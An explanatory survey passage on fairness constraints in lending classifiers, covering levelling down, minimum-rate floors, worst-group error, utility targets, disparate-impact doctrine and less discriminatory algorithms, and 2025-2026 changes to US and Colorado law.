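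Slightly tightening the fairness tolerance sometimes raises the training loss and moves the decision boundary without changing anyone's decision, so neither group gains. At other points, it turns an approval into a rejection without adding an approval elsewhere. On the Adult data, neither women's nor men's welfare rose or fell steadily as the tolerance changed.

Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle, which requires a planner to prefer one option to another when everybody does. Part of this result is weaker than it sounds, because if no decision changes, the error rate stays the same and only the training objective gets worse. The constraint is also a surrogate for the true disparity, so tightening it need not reduce that disparity.

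The example of the attribute-blind lender shows that the stronger part of the result does not depend on surrogates. As the tolerance for demographic parity falls from 0.30 to 0.10, loans to A fall from 300 to 100, loans to B fall from 150 to 50, and the lender loses accuracy. A group-aware lender under the same constraint never has to reduce B's approvals, because it responds to a tighter tolerance by raising the threshold for A and lowering it for B. Barring the lender from using the group can therefore harm the group the constraint is meant to help.

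### Scarce goods and the value of equality

The levelling-down objection applies only when nobody gains from A's loss, and when the good is scarce, someone often does. If the lender must make exactly 450 loans, equal opportunity moves 58 of them from A to B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that limited resources force on a group from those that a fairness method adds unnecessarily. Only the unnecessary losses are levelling down. But even a forced exchange can be a poor one. Among applicants who would repay, A loses about 46 loans and B gains about 12.

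The value of some goods to one person also depends on how much others have. If members of both groups bid for the same houses, easier credit for A raises the prices that B's members pay. Cutting loans to A could then help B even if B gets no more loans.

A different reply is that equality matters in itself. If a court wrongly detains members of one group more often than members of another, the first group may reasonably conclude that the court values their liberty less, and this harm comes from the difference between the groups. Hu and Chen accept that a sum of utilities leaves out some reasons for limiting inequality. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider such reasons and do not rule out levelling down in every case, but they object that researchers in the field rarely measure or report what would justify it.

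These replies work better for some decisions than for others. Missing more cancers in one group does not free up treatment for the other, and it is hard to see how it would show respect to either. For loans, much depends on whether the records are accurate. If biased labels make creditworthy applicants in group B look like bad risks, approving more of B may lead to far fewer bad loans than the records suggest.

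### Floors and worst-group errors

One way to avoid levelling down is to require a minimum true positive rate in each group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call a minimum rate constraint. If the group-aware lender must approve at least 70% of the good risks in each group, A already exceeds the minimum, at 86%. To raise B from 63% to 70%, the lender approves 65 of B's low scorers, of whom 13 would repay. Nobody in A loses a loan, and the error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.239, slightly less than under exact equal opportunity.

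A floor still permits some levelling down. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, notes that a group's true positive rate can fall under a floor if this improves accuracy and the rate stays above the minimum. This can happen when the original classifier was not the most accurate one. The toolkit therefore has a separate setting that keeps groups' rates from falling.

A floor on true positive rates alone also allows a constant predictor, because approving everyone gives each group a rate of 1. *Resource-constrained Fairness* raises the question of why, if people are harmed by not being selected, one should not select everyone. Ruling this out requires a second constraint, such as a cap on false positives or on the number of loans.

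With such a cap, feasibility depends on the data. Suppose the example lender can make at most 450 loans. A constant predictor then gives each group a true positive rate of at most 0.45, while the best group-aware rule reaches about 0.692 in both groups. A floor of 0.65 is therefore feasible, although no constant predictor meets it, and a floor of 0.70 is infeasible.

The lender can check whether the floors are strictly feasible by solving a linear program that maximises the smallest margin above any floor. They are strictly feasible if the maximum is positive. This maximum margin also replaces the tolerance in the bound on the multipliers. It falls from 0.042 for a floor of 0.65 to 0.002 for a floor of 0.69, which makes the bound many times looser.

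A cap on each group's error raises the same issue. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) give an algorithm for capping each group's average loss. With enough data, it very probably returns either a predictor that nearly meets every cap and is nearly as accurate as the best one that meets them, or a notice that no predictor meets them all. They suggest reading the notice as a sign that the lender needs more data on the group that misses its cap, or more informative features.

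Minimising the worst group's error avoids the question of feasibility, because the cap becomes part of what the lender optimises:

minimise t subject to err_A(f) ≤ t and err_B(f) ≤ t.

Any classifier is strictly feasible if t is larger than its worst group error, so Slater's condition holds in every population. The optimal multipliers sum to 1 and act as weights on the groups' errors. This objective also rules out constant classifiers whenever the features allow a lower worst-group error than any constant classifier achieves, as they do in the running example.

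*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that no group has a higher error under a rule that minimises the highest group error than under a rule that equalises errors. If the equalising rule gives every group an error of e, the highest group error under the minimising rule is at most e, so no group's error exceeds e.

However, minimising the worst error does not always prevent levelling down. In the earlier case, the lowest possible errors are 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B. Deciding a quarter of A's applications by coin toss raises A's error to 0.20 but leaves the worst error at 0.20, so this rule also minimises the worst error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* excludes the rule by minimising the second-highest group error among the solutions that minimise the highest, then the third-highest, and so on. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) instead considers only classifiers for which no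 alternative lowers one group's risk without raising another's. Either refinement restores A's error to 0.10.

None of this helps good risks in B, who are rejected more often than good risks in A. In the running example, both groups already have the lowest possible error of 0.20, so minimising the worst group error leaves the true positive rates at 0.86 in A and 0.63 in B.

### Utility targets

A lender or regulator can also set targets for the utility applicants get from decisions. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a target requiring equal shares of each group to reach a decent level of utility can be met by lowering the share in every group. A minimum for each group's expected utility cannot be met this way.

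Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant who repays and −1 to one who defaults, since a default damages their credit. A loan is then worth 0.6 on average to a high scorer and −0.6 to a low scorer. Approving all high scorers gives an average utility of 0.36 per applicant in A and 0.18 in B, the most any score-based rule can give each group. A minimum of 0.15 for each group is therefore strictly feasible. No constant classifier meets it, because approving everyone gives B an average of −0.24 and rejecting everyone gives both groups zero. A minimum of 0.20 is infeasible because B can get at most 0.18 under any score-based rule.

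*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes requiring equal utility across groups while letting no group fall below its utility without any fairness requirement. This prevents levelling down, but it can make the constraints impossible to satisfy. In the example, A's utility may not fall below 0.36 and B's cannot rise above 0.18, so the two cannot be equalised without halving A's, which is forbidden. A different cut-off would not help B, but changes such as cheaper loans or better information about who will repay could.

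### Disparate impact and the less discriminatory alternative

American discrimination law generally does not require equal approval rates. Its doctrine of disparate impact instead asks whether a firm could have avoided a disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a case in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice affects groups differently, for example through unequal approval rates.
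2. The firm may answer that the practice serves a business necessity, such as predicting defaults reasonably well.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the firm's purpose equally well with less disparity.

The accuracy cost matters in defining the alternative in the third step. Laufer and colleagues propose that a model qualify if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the firm's and to have a significantly smaller disparity in selection rates. Under this definition, a firm has to remove only the disparity that it can remove without losing accuracy.

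An alternative exists if the firm's model lies far enough above the trade-off curve. In the running example, the unconstrained rule lies on the curve, with an error of 0.20 and a disparity of 0.30, so no alternative qualifies. If the lender's model instead had an error of 0.25 at the same disparity, an attribute-blind alternative with that error could reduce the disparity to about 0.24, and a group-aware one to about 0.13.

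Group-aware rules lose the least accuracy, but they expose a lender to claims under another legal doctrine, disparate treatment. This doctrine covers intentional discrimination and decisions that explicitly take a protected characteristic into account, as separate thresholds for men and women do.

A levelled-down model can also qualify as an alternative if it is accurate enough overall, since the definition compares total accuracy and the gap in selection rates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. It develops a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that no such alternative exists, so weak data tend to favour the firm.

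### The limits of the search

A court cannot settle the matter just by comparing two models' results on past data. Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they made, so the records made after deployment show approval rates but not accuracy. Laufer and colleagues show that measuring accuracy on the firm's original data and disparity on the later applicants does not solve the problem, because a meaningless rule can score perfectly on both. The rule approves exactly the people in the original data who repaid, and everyone in the later data. It produces no disparity among the later applicants, but it has no value to the lender because it treats them all the same.

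That rule is absurd, but no clear line separates it from a flexible model that has memorised its training data. Developers normally detect memorisation by testing a model on data they have kept aside, but a court has no such data because both sides have already seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether a proposed model would reasonably generalise, partly by considering how complex it is.

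The choice of data also affects what a firm can be blamed for. Suppose a firm chose arbitrarily between two models that looked equally good during development, and data from later applicants showed that the one it rejected had less disparity. Laufer and colleagues recommend judging the firm's past conduct by the data available at the time. The later data are also useful if the aim is to improve future decisions.

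They also examine the defence that differences in base rates make a trade-off unavoidable. If both kinds of mistake count equally, their theorem gives a threshold for the error rate equal to

(smaller group's share of the population) × (difference in base rates).

A firm whose error rate is at or above the threshold cannot use the base rates alone to show that zero disparity would reduce accuracy. In the running example, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.09. The lender's error rate of 0.20 is well above that, yet no rule based on the available scores can reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. The alternative in the theorem may use the true outcomes, which no lender knows in advance. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem rules out one general argument for the firm without showing that a usable alternative exists.

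Finding the best alternative can be hard even with complete information about the population. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any deterministic classifier has less disparity at the same utility is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The firm must approve or reject identical applicants as a group, which makes the problem similar to picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. If the firm can randomise its decisions, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Even for deterministic classifiers, an efficient algorithm can get as close to the minimum disparity as the firm wants. So if an alternative counts only when it improves on the firm's model by a meaningful amount, the firm largely loses the defence that finding one is computationally too hard.

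In practice, a simple search can reduce disparity, because many models have nearly the same accuracy but make different decisions about individuals (model multiplicity). On the Adult data, Laufer and colleagues trained up to 100 random forests on different resamples of the training set and picked the one with the least disparity on separate evaluation data. The more models they trained, the lower the average disparity on new test data, with no loss of utility. But with more candidates, the search was less likely to pick the one with the least disparity on the test data, so a firm that searched sensibly may still have passed over a better model.

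### American law in 2026

An executive order of April 23, 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Justice Department then rescinded its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

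The change that most affects the lender in the running example is a final rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published in April 2026. The rule, effective July 21, 2026, removes the "effects test" from the bureau's regulation on equal credit opportunity, where it had stood since 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the underlying statute.

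Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), these claims remain available for most home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and the new rule will probably matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. State laws can still cover those products. New Jersey, for example, adopted its own disparate-impact rules in 2025. Whether a lender has to look for a less discriminatory model therefore depends increasingly on the type of credit and the state.

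Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further, giving developers and users of high-risk AI systems a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reported. On May 14, 2026, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies from January 1, 2027. The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for risk management programmes (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

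Under the new law, people who receive an adverse decision can ask to correct their personal data and have a human reconsider the case. Developers and users of these systems remain liable for unlawful discrimination under Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.
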